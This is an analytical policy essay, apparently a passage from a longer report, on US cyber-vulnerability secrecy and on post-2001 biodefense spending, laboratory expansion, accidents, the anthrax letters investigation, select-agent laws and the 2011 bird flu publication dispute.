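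This dispute matters less for hospitals and companies than it seems. It concerns the competing needs of spying and attacking, and both organisations would still want to keep flaws secret if they had different leaders. Another of the review group's proposals, to move the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, would have helped more. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches. It argued that people who break into networks know best how to protect them. That may be true, but the merger left the defenders with less independence to argue for reporting a flaw.

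### What the spies can offer

Defenders of the military and intelligence role point out that civilians often learn of an attack because an intelligence agency detected it in advance. The NSA's warning about EternalBlue is an example, and Schneier, one of the agency's sharper critics, thinks the warning "prevented a true disaster". In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw and for the first time let Microsoft publicly credit the agency. In December 2021, at Ukraine's request, Cyber Command sent a team there to search for Russian hackers in government networks. On a smaller scale, DC3, a Pentagon centre, handled 128 usable reports of flaws in defence contractors' systems in 2025.

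Joint advisories let the agencies publish what they know without revealing how they learned it. The 2024 warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American infrastructure, gave companies signs to look for in their own networks. The FBI had recently obtained a court order to remove the group's software from hundreds of American routers, many in homes and small offices, but researchers found the group rebuilding its network within the year. Such operations delay attackers and may not be able to do more.

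Private companies also do much of this work. When Bossert blamed North Korea for WannaCry, he thanked Microsoft and Facebook for disabling some of its hackers' operations, according to The Washington Times (2017). The intelligence agencies' strongest case is that they can see things companies can't, such as a foreign government's plans. But they classify the intelligence they gain from secret software flaws, while the damage from a leak is public, so their record may look worse than it is. Outsiders also can't check whether the intelligence was valuable enough to justify the heavy damage from WannaCry and NotPetya.

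### Cyber on the five measures

The security framing brought far more money to cybersecurity than to climate change, and civilian departments got a good share of it. The intelligence agencies' spending is mostly classified, and the civilian gains have proved easier to reverse.

Treating cyber threats as a security problem led to a military command, operations abroad and deadlines for patching government computers, but it is harder to show that harm fell. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Most of that was fraud, which neither Cyber Command nor the NSA exists to stop, and more victims may now report it. Intelligence warnings have helped civilian networks in particular cases, but the largest documented leak of an NSA tool led to billions of dollars of damage to them. The public evidence that civilian rules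 and repairs made those networks safer is stronger than the evidence that military control did.

Secrecy grew and has mostly remained. Burton and Lain criticize agencies for classifying too much about cyber threats. The first year for which the public has a figure from the disclosure process came 13 years after the process was created. Leaks and lawsuits did more to make the process public than any official's decision.

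The NSA has certified cyber security courses since 1999 and now does so at more than 400 colleges. Federal scholarships pay students who go on to work for the government. But Snowden's disclosures pushed civilian researchers to work against the agency. In 2014 the engineers who set the internet's technical standards declared mass surveillance an attack that their designs should resist. Encrypted traffic has since grown from a minority of web traffic to nearly all of it.

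Civilian control weakened most over military operations. Civilians kept more say over software flaws, because the White House oversees the board that reviews them and several civilian departments vote on it. Their say over flaws is weakest where an exception keeps a flaw from reaching the board, or where the civilian agency that should argue for the public has lost a third of its staff.

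## What did the US biodefense money after 2001 pay for, and what did it displace?

Biodefense covers programmes to prevent, detect or treat deliberate attacks with disease agents. In the United States it was mainly a military concern until the 1990s, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and Iraq appeared to be hiding a biological weapons programme. Bill Clinton launched a national programme in 1998. His counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, wrote in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that the health department had joined the national security apparatus for the first time. He admitted that many people thought the programme exaggerated the threat.

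So the security framing was in place before the attack that brought the money. In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. The letters infected at least 22 people and killed five, and some 30,000 others needed antibiotics as a precaution, according to Leonard Cole's ten-year review for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, more than two weeks after the first letters went out. By then nine people had caught the disease, and doctors or laboratories had misdiagnosed it.

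### Several totals

Civilian biodefense spending rose from roughly $0.7 billion in the 2001 budget year to about $4 billion in 2002. It peaked near $8 billion in 2005, then settled between $5 billion and $6 billion a year. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts the total from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the amount proposed for 2014.

Other counts give different totals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) includes more military funding and the money the postal service received after the anthrax letters. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars. The health department's share comes from this wider count.

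| Budget year | Health department | Civilian programmes | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.3 | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 3.0 | about 4 | 5.0 |
| 2005 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| 2006 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 2007 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The 2005 peak is mostly a bookkeeping effect. Congress set aside $2.5 billion that year for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs, and officials had until 2008 to commit it. Another BioShield instalment pushed the 2009 total above $8 billion. Excluding these sums, spending jumped in 2002, grew for a few more years and then levelled off.

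There is no official total for US biodefense spending. Departments request the money separately, and the White House budget office does not add up the requests, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018). Analysts therefore decide programme by programme what to include. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, an article about research on horsepox, gives only $1.6 billion for 2017, because it separates defence against biological weapons from a health security budget of $13 billion.

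Sell and Watson also classed $13.9 billion of their total, or 18 percent, as spending on programmes solely for biodefense, such as research on anthrax vaccine. The other $64.9 billion went to programmes that also had other purposes, including hospital preparedness and most research on infectious disease. Cole concluded from similar figures that other research had benefited substantially, but that is more than the figures show, because the split is based on each programme's purpose and not on how it spent its money. A research programme's whole budget counts as multi-purpose even if many of its grants are about anthrax.

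About two thirds of the spending Sell and Watson counted went to the health department and 12 percent to the Pentagon, although they left out programmes that served only soldiers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put prevention, meaning efforts to keep biological weapons out of people's hands, at under 2 percent of the spending it counted.

### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organized the letter. The signers objected to changes at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that received most of the biodefense research money.

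The signers compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. The number of grants that mentioned prioritized bioweapons agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, rose from 33 to 497. Grants on model organisms, the microbes biologists use to study how bacteria work in general, fell by 41 percent, and grants on disease-causing microbes unrelated to biodefense fell by 27 percent. The letter called this a diversion of money from projects of high importance to public health, and a crisis for microbiology.

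NIAID replied within two weeks. According to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), the government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research and could have given the money to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security instead. The money was therefore an addition to NIAID's other funding. NIAID's budget for everything else rose by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of the NIH.

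NIAID also said the letter's count was incomplete. It covered four of the review panels that judged grants on how bacteria work, when there were 21 such panels in 2000 and 30 by 2004. It relied on searching project summaries, where the word "plague" appears in many grants that are not about plague. It also compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months.

The last fault is easy to correct by dividing each total by the length of its period.

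| Grants in the letter's count | 1996–2000 | Per year | 2001–Jan. 2005 | Per year | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons agents | 33 | 7 | 497 | 115 | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 125 | 457 | 105 | −16% |
| Model organisms | 490 | 98 | 289 | 67 | −32% |

The falls are smaller on these figures, but they remain. The four panels' applicants won about 108 more grants a year on bioweapons agents and about 51 fewer on the other two subjects. If the categories don't overlap, losses in those two subjects offset roughly half the growth in biodefense grants, and the rest was a net increase.

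NIAID's institute-wide figures are compatible with this. It supported 3,168 research project grants outside biodefense in 2000 and expected to support 3,280 in 2005, a rise of 3.5 percent. The letter's figures imply about 31 fewer model-organism grants a year. If each grant lasts four years, NIAID would eventually have about 125 fewer running at once, which is less than 4 percent of its non-biodefense total. Because NIAID also pays for research on AIDS, malaria and allergies, that total could still grow despite a loss of this size in one field.

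New money can also draw scientists away from a subject without anyone cutting its budget. In 2004 NIAID funded 316 biodefense applications, a success rate of 25.9 percent, and 845 others, a rate of 23.5 percent. Those rates imply about 1,200 biodefense applications and 3,600 others, so biodefense attracted about a quarter of the total. Four years earlier, NIAID had supported only 82 biodefense project grants. Some of the applicants must have been newcomers, but many were probably bacteriologists who had changed subject. When asked about this shift, NIAID described it as an opportunity for experienced researchers.

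Part of the change was only in how research was labeled. NIAID's biodefense list included more than fifty organisms, among them *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which the letter had called important to public health. Spending on *Salmonella* research rose by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004. Scientists also had a reason to mention anthrax in summaries of work they would have done anyway, which would inflate the letter's count without changing the science.

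Settling the dispute would require every NIAID application and grant from all the panels, sorted by what the scientist actually studied. Researchers could then follow the people who held model-organism grants in 2000 and count how many had switched to bioweapons agents by 2005, found another funder or closed their laboratories. A comparison with bacteriology funded by a different NIH institute, one with little biodefense money, would show how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Cole notes that a review of the dispute in *Science* found the numbers too "convoluted" to give a clear answer.

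NIAID was probably right about the budget, and the microbiologists about their own field. NIAID's position weakened over time, as its grants outside biodefense fell from 3,478 in 2003 to 3,280 in 2005 while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. It blamed inflation and a flat budget, but under a flat budget, protecting one subject leaves less money for the others.

Peter Gilligan, a microbiologist at the University of North Carolina, objected in *Biodefense cost and consequence* (Goodman, 2004) that the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on new biodefense products when proven drugs could stop pregnant women in Africa from passing HIV to their children. His comparison of the benefits is persuasive, since almost nobody catches anthrax. But in a single speech in January 2003, George W. Bush asked for about $6 billion for biodefense medicines and $15 billion for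 AIDS abroad, so biodefense spending probably did not displace AIDS spending.

### Medicines with one customer

Few companies will develop a smallpox treatment on their own, because the only likely buyer is a government. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 promised them that buyer. It gave the government new powers over the development, purchase and use of such products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), and Congress provided $5.6 billion to spend over ten years.

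BioShield's first contract failed. In 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine to market, and its HIV vaccine had failed the year before. The anthrax vaccine proved unstable, the company missed its deadlines, and officials cancelled the contract in December 2006, leaving the country without the vaccine it had planned on. The contract protected taxpayers from most of the loss, and BioShield got nearly all of its money back, but the NIH had already given VaxGen almost $100 million for the project. Cole blames the failure on officials' haste to show progress.

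By the end of 2012, BioShield had bought nearly 29 million doses of an older anthrax vaccine for about $690 million and ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine for $505 million. It also bought 200,000 doses of botulism antitoxin at about $2,000 each and 10,000 courses of an anthrax antibody treatment at about $14,000 each. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports 11 new products in the national stockpile. Congress and the health department moved about $2 billion of BioShield's fund to other uses, mainly developing new medicines.

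Biodefense research produced fewer products than its leaders had promised. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, said in 2002 that within ten years the institute would produce a vaccine and treatments for each of about two dozen bioweapons diseases. Many experts thought the goal unrealistic at the time. Six years later, no company was manufacturing any of these vaccines or treatments commercially, according to Scientific American.

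BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than thirty cities, has a weaker record. It was supposed to detect an attack before people fell ill. In 2010 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found "serious technical and operational challenges", and by 2014 the administration had stopped requesting money for a more advanced version. Sell and Watson put the programme's cost since 2007 at about $750 million, including the 2014 request.

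The best argument for buying medicines nobody uses is that they are insurance. The stockpile's value therefore depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. In 2008 a congressional commission concluded that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years and that the weapon would likely be biological. No such biological attack occurred, which is some evidence that the commission exaggerated the danger, but the country could also have been lucky.

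### The smallpox campaign

In December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Bush announced a plan to vaccinate people against smallpox, which had been extinct in nature for a quarter century. Officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have kept samples of the virus. According to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, the plan was to vaccinate about 10 million health workers, emergency workers, police and military personnel, and then members of the public who volunteered. The first civilian stage was meant to cover up to 500,000 people who would treat the first cases.

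About 40,000 civilians accepted the smallpox vaccine before the campaign faded in 2003. The armed forces, which could order people to take it, vaccinated more than 450,000 in about six months. ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher, attributes the civilian campaign's failure to poor communication and worry about side effects. The vaccine contained a live virus that occasionally made people seriously ill, and doctors found that it could also inflame the heart. By the time Congress agreed in April 2003 to compensate people injured by the vaccine, most of those invited had already declined it. Inspectors found no smallpox in Iraq after the US-led invasion.

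Congress and the president had accepted the threat, which was enough to produce money and vaccine. But the vaccination campaign also needed the cooperation of nurses and hospital managers, who had to weigh a known risk to themselves and their patients against an attack that might never come. In securitization theory's terms, the budget and the vaccinations had different enabling audiences. The refusals made sense on the evidence they had, although they would have been harmful if smallpox had appeared.

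### State health departments and hospitals

Local health departments had struggled with the anthrax letters, so Congress gave them a share of the money. A bill that Bush signed in January 2002 provided $2.9 billion to counter bioterrorism, including $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge in which many of the country's roughly 2,000 labs bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to answer calls at any hour. Much of this was useful against ordinary outbreaks, and Congress might not have paid for it without the security argument.

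Funding fell as memories of the anthrax letters faded. The state and local preparedness grants proposed for 2014 were 30 percent below their 2002 level, before allowing for inflation, and the proposed hospital grants were 46 percent below their 2006 level. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and fears of bird flu in 2005, Congress widened the programme to natural epidemics. But *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* points out that this broader mission lacked stable funding for routine public health. Emergency grants could pay for a plan or a training exercise, but a health department also needs permanent staff to trace tuberculosis cases every week. Local departments lost tens of thousands of jobs after the 2008 recession.

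The national stockpile was better funded, with about $7 billion up to 2014, but its contents reflected the original fear of a biological attack. Officials kept enough smallpox vaccine for 300 million people. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine alone took nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget through most of the 2010s. Officials gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them.

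### Did it help when outbreaks came?

Biodefense research helped most clearly against Ebola, which was on the list of likely weapons. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, about a third of patients given either of two new antibody drugs died, compared with half of those given an older one. NIAID had developed one of the new drugs, and the health department's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) had helped pay for the other. Drug companies had little commercial reason to invest in a disease that mostly kills poor Africans, so the security argument probably saved lives here.

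The smallpox vaccine and drug that BioShield had supported had mixed results against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the United States gave more than a million doses of the vaccine, a safer type than earlier ones, and later studies found that two doses prevented at least two thirds of cases. But most of the 20 million doses in the original order had expired, and people queued for hours in the first weeks. BioShield had also ordered 1.7 million courses of the drug for $433 million. Two trials that reported in 2024 found that it did not make mpox patients heal faster. It may still work against smallpox, but nobody can test that in people.

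BARDA has also funded work on a more ordinary danger, drug-resistant bacteria, awarding $959 million between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Antibiotics, like anthrax drugs, bring companies too little profit, so an agency created to fund biodefense drugs could also fund antibiotics.

COVID-19 was a much harder test. The vaccines were the great success, and biodefense contributed to them. BARDA, which Congress had created in 2006, managed many of the contracts for developing and making them. The BioShield Act had let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow unapproved medicines in a declared emergency, as *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* explains. The FDA used this provision to authorize the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. NIAID had also put the SARS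 coronavirus on its biodefense list by 2005, and its scientists' later work on MERS, a related virus, produced the spike protein design used in the two main American vaccines.

It is hard to say how much of this the country would have had without the biodefense money. The vaccines also depended on decades of ordinary NIH grants and on HIV research, and a government facing a pandemic would have found some way to pay manufacturers. Even so, having an office with experienced staff and legal powers already in place saved at least weeks, at a time when thousands of Americans were dying each day.

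The emergency power that sped up the vaccines also slowed testing. After the health secretary declared an emergency on 4 February 2020, hospital laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own tests, which they could normally use without it. The government's test kit had a faulty component, so for most of February the country could test very few people. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February. South Korea had prepared for a natural coronavirus outbreak, which turned out to be the better guess. It had created its own emergency procedure after a MERS outbreak in 2015 and was already testing thousands of people a day.

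The stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks when officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Emergent BioSolutions, which made the stockpile's anthrax vaccine, ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine at a Baltimore factory. The government had paid in 2012 to have that factory ready for a pandemic.

More than a million Americans died of COVID-19. An international index published in October 2019 had ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, though the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had warned in 2018 that the country was more vulnerable than it should be "to a biological crisis of any scale". Many of the deaths had causes that biodefense could not have fixed, including poor underlying health, political quarrels over masks and refusal of the vaccines. HSToday, a homeland security publication, judged that some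 of the programmes created after 2001 had helped at the start but that critical gaps remained. That seems fair. Biodefense did best at developing products, which had received the steadiest money, and worst at the everyday work of testing, tracing and supplying hospitals.

### The NIH drops the label

On 30 January 2026, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced a "complete transformation" of NIAID, shifting it from its old emphasis on HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness to immunology and infections that affect Americans now. Officials told staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages, according to *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, a *Nature* investigation reprinted in *Scientific American*. Employees expected a review of grants in these areas to follow. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion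 budget was going to biodefense and emerging diseases.

Bhattacharya and two colleagues argued in a commentary that NIAID's work had neither prevented the pandemic nor spared Americans one of the highest excess death rates in the developed world. But NIAID funds research and never set the rules on masks or school closures, and the vaccines its research helped create prevented a great many deaths. The commentary's better argument was that allergies, autoimmune disorders and common infections harm people every year, while the next pandemic is hypothetical. The microbiologists of 2005 reasoned similarly when they asked for more work on diseases of public health importance, although they also wanted more basic research on microbes.

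Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's centre on emerging infectious diseases, replied that the two goals depend on each other, since people with chronic illnesses are in more danger during a pandemic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that few other American agencies have the money or facilities for basic research on these threats. That is a strong reason to move slowly, because companies have little incentive to study a virus that may never spread, just as they had little incentive to make an anthrax drug in 2004.

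Deleting the words will not by itself change the research NIAID funds. In 2003 the institute began using biodefense money for anthrax and plague studies that it had previously funded as ordinary microbiology, and it could now fund them as ordinary microbiology again. Its grant renewals will show whether the research has ended or been relabeled.

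## Did the growth of biodefense bring secrecy, accidents and restrictions on science?

After the anthrax letters of 2001, American officials decided that the country had too few laboratories for studying dangerous germs safely, and biodefense money paid for many new high-containment ones. These are built to biosafety level 3, for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, or to level 4, for the most dangerous germs, which usually have no vaccine or treatment. The new laboratories gave more people access to such germs at a time when Congress was restricting it.

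### Laboratories that nobody counted

The United States had five level 4 laboratories before the 2001 attacks. By October 2007 it had 15, counting at least one still being planned, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Level 3 laboratories were harder to count. The government knew of 1,356 that worked with "select agents", the germs and toxins it regulates most strictly. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg put the total for all level 3 laboratories at 4,000 to 5,000 or more.

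GAO asked twelve federal departments and agencies whether it was their job to track all these laboratories, and whether they knew how many there were. All twelve answered no to both questions, though the FBI needed the information to trace germs after an attack. Nobody was responsible for judging the laboratories' combined risk, or whether the country needed so many.

Some of the laboratories were built for good reasons. States wanted to test suspicious samples themselves, and their public health departments went from 69 level 3 laboratories in 2001 to 139 in 2003. Many owners also built to level 3 standards for future use but did less dangerous work, so the number of laboratories overstates the amount of risky research. These reasons do not explain why the government kept no list of the laboratories.

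According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO found the same gap in 2009 and again in July 2014, when it called oversight fragmented and said that separate agencies' missions and budgets had driven the expansion. The number of institutions registered for select agents fell from about 400 in 2012 to fewer than 250 by 2020, but that count leaves out laboratories that work only with other germs. In August 2026 the NIH proposed that its biosafety rules, which cover genetically engineered material, also cover natural germs that cause human disease. The rules would apply only to institutions that receive NIH funding (NIH, 2026).

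### What the accident figures leave out

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a feverish illness that doesn't spread easily between people, while helping with an experiment. She was an expert on tuberculosis but had no training in the germ that infected her. Her doctor first diagnosed flu, and it took about two months to identify the disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates such laboratories, inspected the university 13 days after she was infected and had no way of knowing about the infection.

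The university did not report the infection. When GAO's investigators visited that November and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, officials did not mention it. The infection became public in 2007 because a small watchdog group requested the university's records. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

Official figures look reassuring. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) cites a review of 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, which found no thefts. Only one of the 88 reported losses was confirmed, a shipment that the FBI concluded had been destroyed in transit. The other 639 reports were of releases, which include possible exposures inside a laboratory. Eleven workers fell ill, but none died or infected anyone else. Morse was not a neutral judge, since he worked at the CDC and had helped design the original rules, but he did not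 claim that the rules had prevented thefts.

The laboratories supplied these reports themselves, and they had reasons to keep quiet, since an accident can bring bad publicity and cost a university its grants. They also could not report what they had not noticed. In 2009 the army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, found 9,202 vials that were not listed in its database of about 66,000 items. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead, to well over 100 laboratories. No one is known to have fallen ill. Some of these shipments went out during the years for which the official figures showed a single confirmed loss.

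GAO suggested copying aviation, where investigators study mistakes without blaming individuals. That would probably produce better accident figures than harsher penalties would. The current records support the claim that serious harm has been rare, but they are a poor guide to how often something goes wrong.

### The suspect inside the programme

In August 2008 the FBI announced that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the American biodefense programme who had worked at Fort Detrick for 27 years, mostly on anthrax. Ivins had killed himself days earlier, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. Investigators had linked the spores to a flask in his care and found that he had spent unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had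 also worked at Fort Detrick, and the government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the bureau's laboratory methods. In February 2011 the council's committee agreed that investigators had identified the anthrax strain correctly but concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee's head said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The FBI answered that it had always relied on the whole investigation. The case against Ivins is plausible, but more than a hundred other people had access to the flask's contents, and the strongest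 evidence for singling him out is circumstantial.

The attack that persuaded Congress to expand biodefense may have been carried out by someone who worked in biodefense. If so, the expansion multiplied the number of people who could carry out another. Leitenberg estimates that several hundred scientists worked with these germs before 2001. By August 2008 the government had approved 14,797 people for access to them, though this comparison exaggerates the growth because the later figure includes technicians and support staff. Nobody is known to have used these laboratories for an attack since 2001. Everyone with access now has to pass a security check, but Ivins kept his access for years after those checks began.

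One suspected attacker is too few to calculate a risk from, but better evidence supports the claim that wider access brings more risk, even if Ivins was innocent. Two outside groups, al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to make weapons from anthrax, and according to Leitenberg neither obtained a strain that causes disease. He also cites Seth Carus's catalogue of crimes involving germs, which found that criminals preferred to get germs from laboratories and culture collections, and that most thieves were insiders.

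Leitenberg thinks official warnings also created risk. In 1999 al Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Such direct evidence that threat inflation got an enemy interested in a weapon is rare, although this is only one memo and the project failed.

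### Who may work with dangerous germs?

The select-agent rules began with a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a false letterhead to buy plague bacteria by mail order. No law stopped him from owning them, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress then made laboratories register if they sent or received the most dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax and learned that laboratories that only kept old samples had never had to register.

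Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required everyone holding a select agent to register. They barred some people from possessing these agents, including those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Possessing a dangerous germ without a peaceful purpose became punishable by up to ten years in prison. Since 2012, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents have had to keep assessing their staff and train them to recognize suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

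Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law. It treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on existing safety rules, some dating from 1900. Morse takes this comparison with the United States from the political scientist Jonathan Tucker, who attributes the difference to framing. But anthrax letters killed people in the United States and not in Germany, so the attack itself may explain much of the difference.

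In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how the American laws had affected research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules don't cover. Morse reports their results, and the last column is derived from them.

| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper |
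|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

If the rise for *Klebsiella* reflects costs that affected all such research, then after adjusting for it, cost per paper still rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of that increase. More of the new research may have used animals in high containment, which is expensive, and a sudden increase in funding will produce fewer papers per dollar until the projects finish. The larger increase for anthrax, which also received the most attention after 2001, fits that explanation.

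Researchers published more papers each year on both anthrax and Ebola, and newcomers joined the field, though many soon left. Anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues, but Ebola researchers did not. The laws may have made each study slower and more expensive, but the funding that came with them was large enough that total output still grew.

In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators in the field said that the government should regulate these agents, although people who had given up such work were presumably less likely to answer. They complained mainly about paperwork, the cost of security and the difficulty of sharing samples. In an earlier survey, about 40 percent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Many feared that an honest mistake could end their careers.

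### The case of Thomas Butler

In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, fearing terrorism. Butler signed a statement saying that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew the statement and said the agents had pressured him into signing it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

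Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, most of them unrelated to the vials. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of smuggling plague samples into the country. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of which concerned money from research contracts that the university said it was owed. The other three concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export permit and with a misleading label. He served two years in prison and lost his career.

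The leaders of two national academies protested to the attorney general that the case would discourage scientists from doing this research. Prosecutors had a fair point about the package, since couriers and customs officers need to know what they are handling. But prosecutors would probably never have examined Butler's contracts if he had not reported the missing vials. Anyone running a laboratory could conclude it was safer to say nothing, which would make the accident figures even less reliable.

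Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, became one of the first people charged under the new law after he kept old anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He avoided prison, but Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that his record could keep him out of the military.

### Secret defence and an open treaty

A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret projects to learn what an enemy could do with germs. The agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment, and planned to recreate an altered germ that Russian scientists had described. Officials said they had used only harmless substitutes in the plant and that lawyers had approved the work. The Department of Homeland Security later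 opened a laboratory at Fort Detrick for similar threat assessment, much of it classified.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on germs for protection. Defensive and offensive research can look much the same in the laboratory, so a project's legality depends largely on its purpose, which other governments have trouble judging when they can't see the work. The treaty has no inspectors, and the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement weeks before the newspaper's report.

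Leitenberg argues that work of this kind weakened the treaty even if American intentions were good. He wrote an article with James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Richard Spertzel, a former weapons inspector. They warned that secret threat assessment could become development that the treaty forbids and encourage other countries to do the same. In a later chapter, Leitenberg criticizes a 2008 paper by government scientists that described how to make and spread a weapon-like form of anthrax. He writes that if inspectors had found such a document in Iraq before the war, it would probably have counted as proof of an offensive programme. He wanted the White House to review all biodefense research, including classified projects, for compliance with the treaty.

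Defenders of these projects argue that nobody can design a detector or a vaccine without understanding the threat, and that publishing the results would help attackers. These arguments justify keeping some findings secret, but not letting each agency decide whether its own work is legal. Leitenberg's evidence that other countries followed the American example is weaker. He notes that the number of national biodefense programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007, but some governments may have been reacting to the anthrax letters or may have begun to report existing work.

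### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had paid for both studies, so the scientists were open about the work, but some people thought it should never have been done.

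*Science* and *Nature* already had the papers when the American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The government had created this board of outside experts after a 2004 report by the National Academy of Sciences on research that could be misused. The board could only advise, and in 2007 it had recommended leaving most oversight to local biosafety committees. Leitenberg considered this hopeless because a study had found that many of those committees barely functioned.

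In December 2011 the board recommended for the first time that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat an experiment. Its members feared that terrorists could use the details and that less careful laboratories could have accidents. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that the work could help with vaccines. Officials could not find a practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

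The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full within months.

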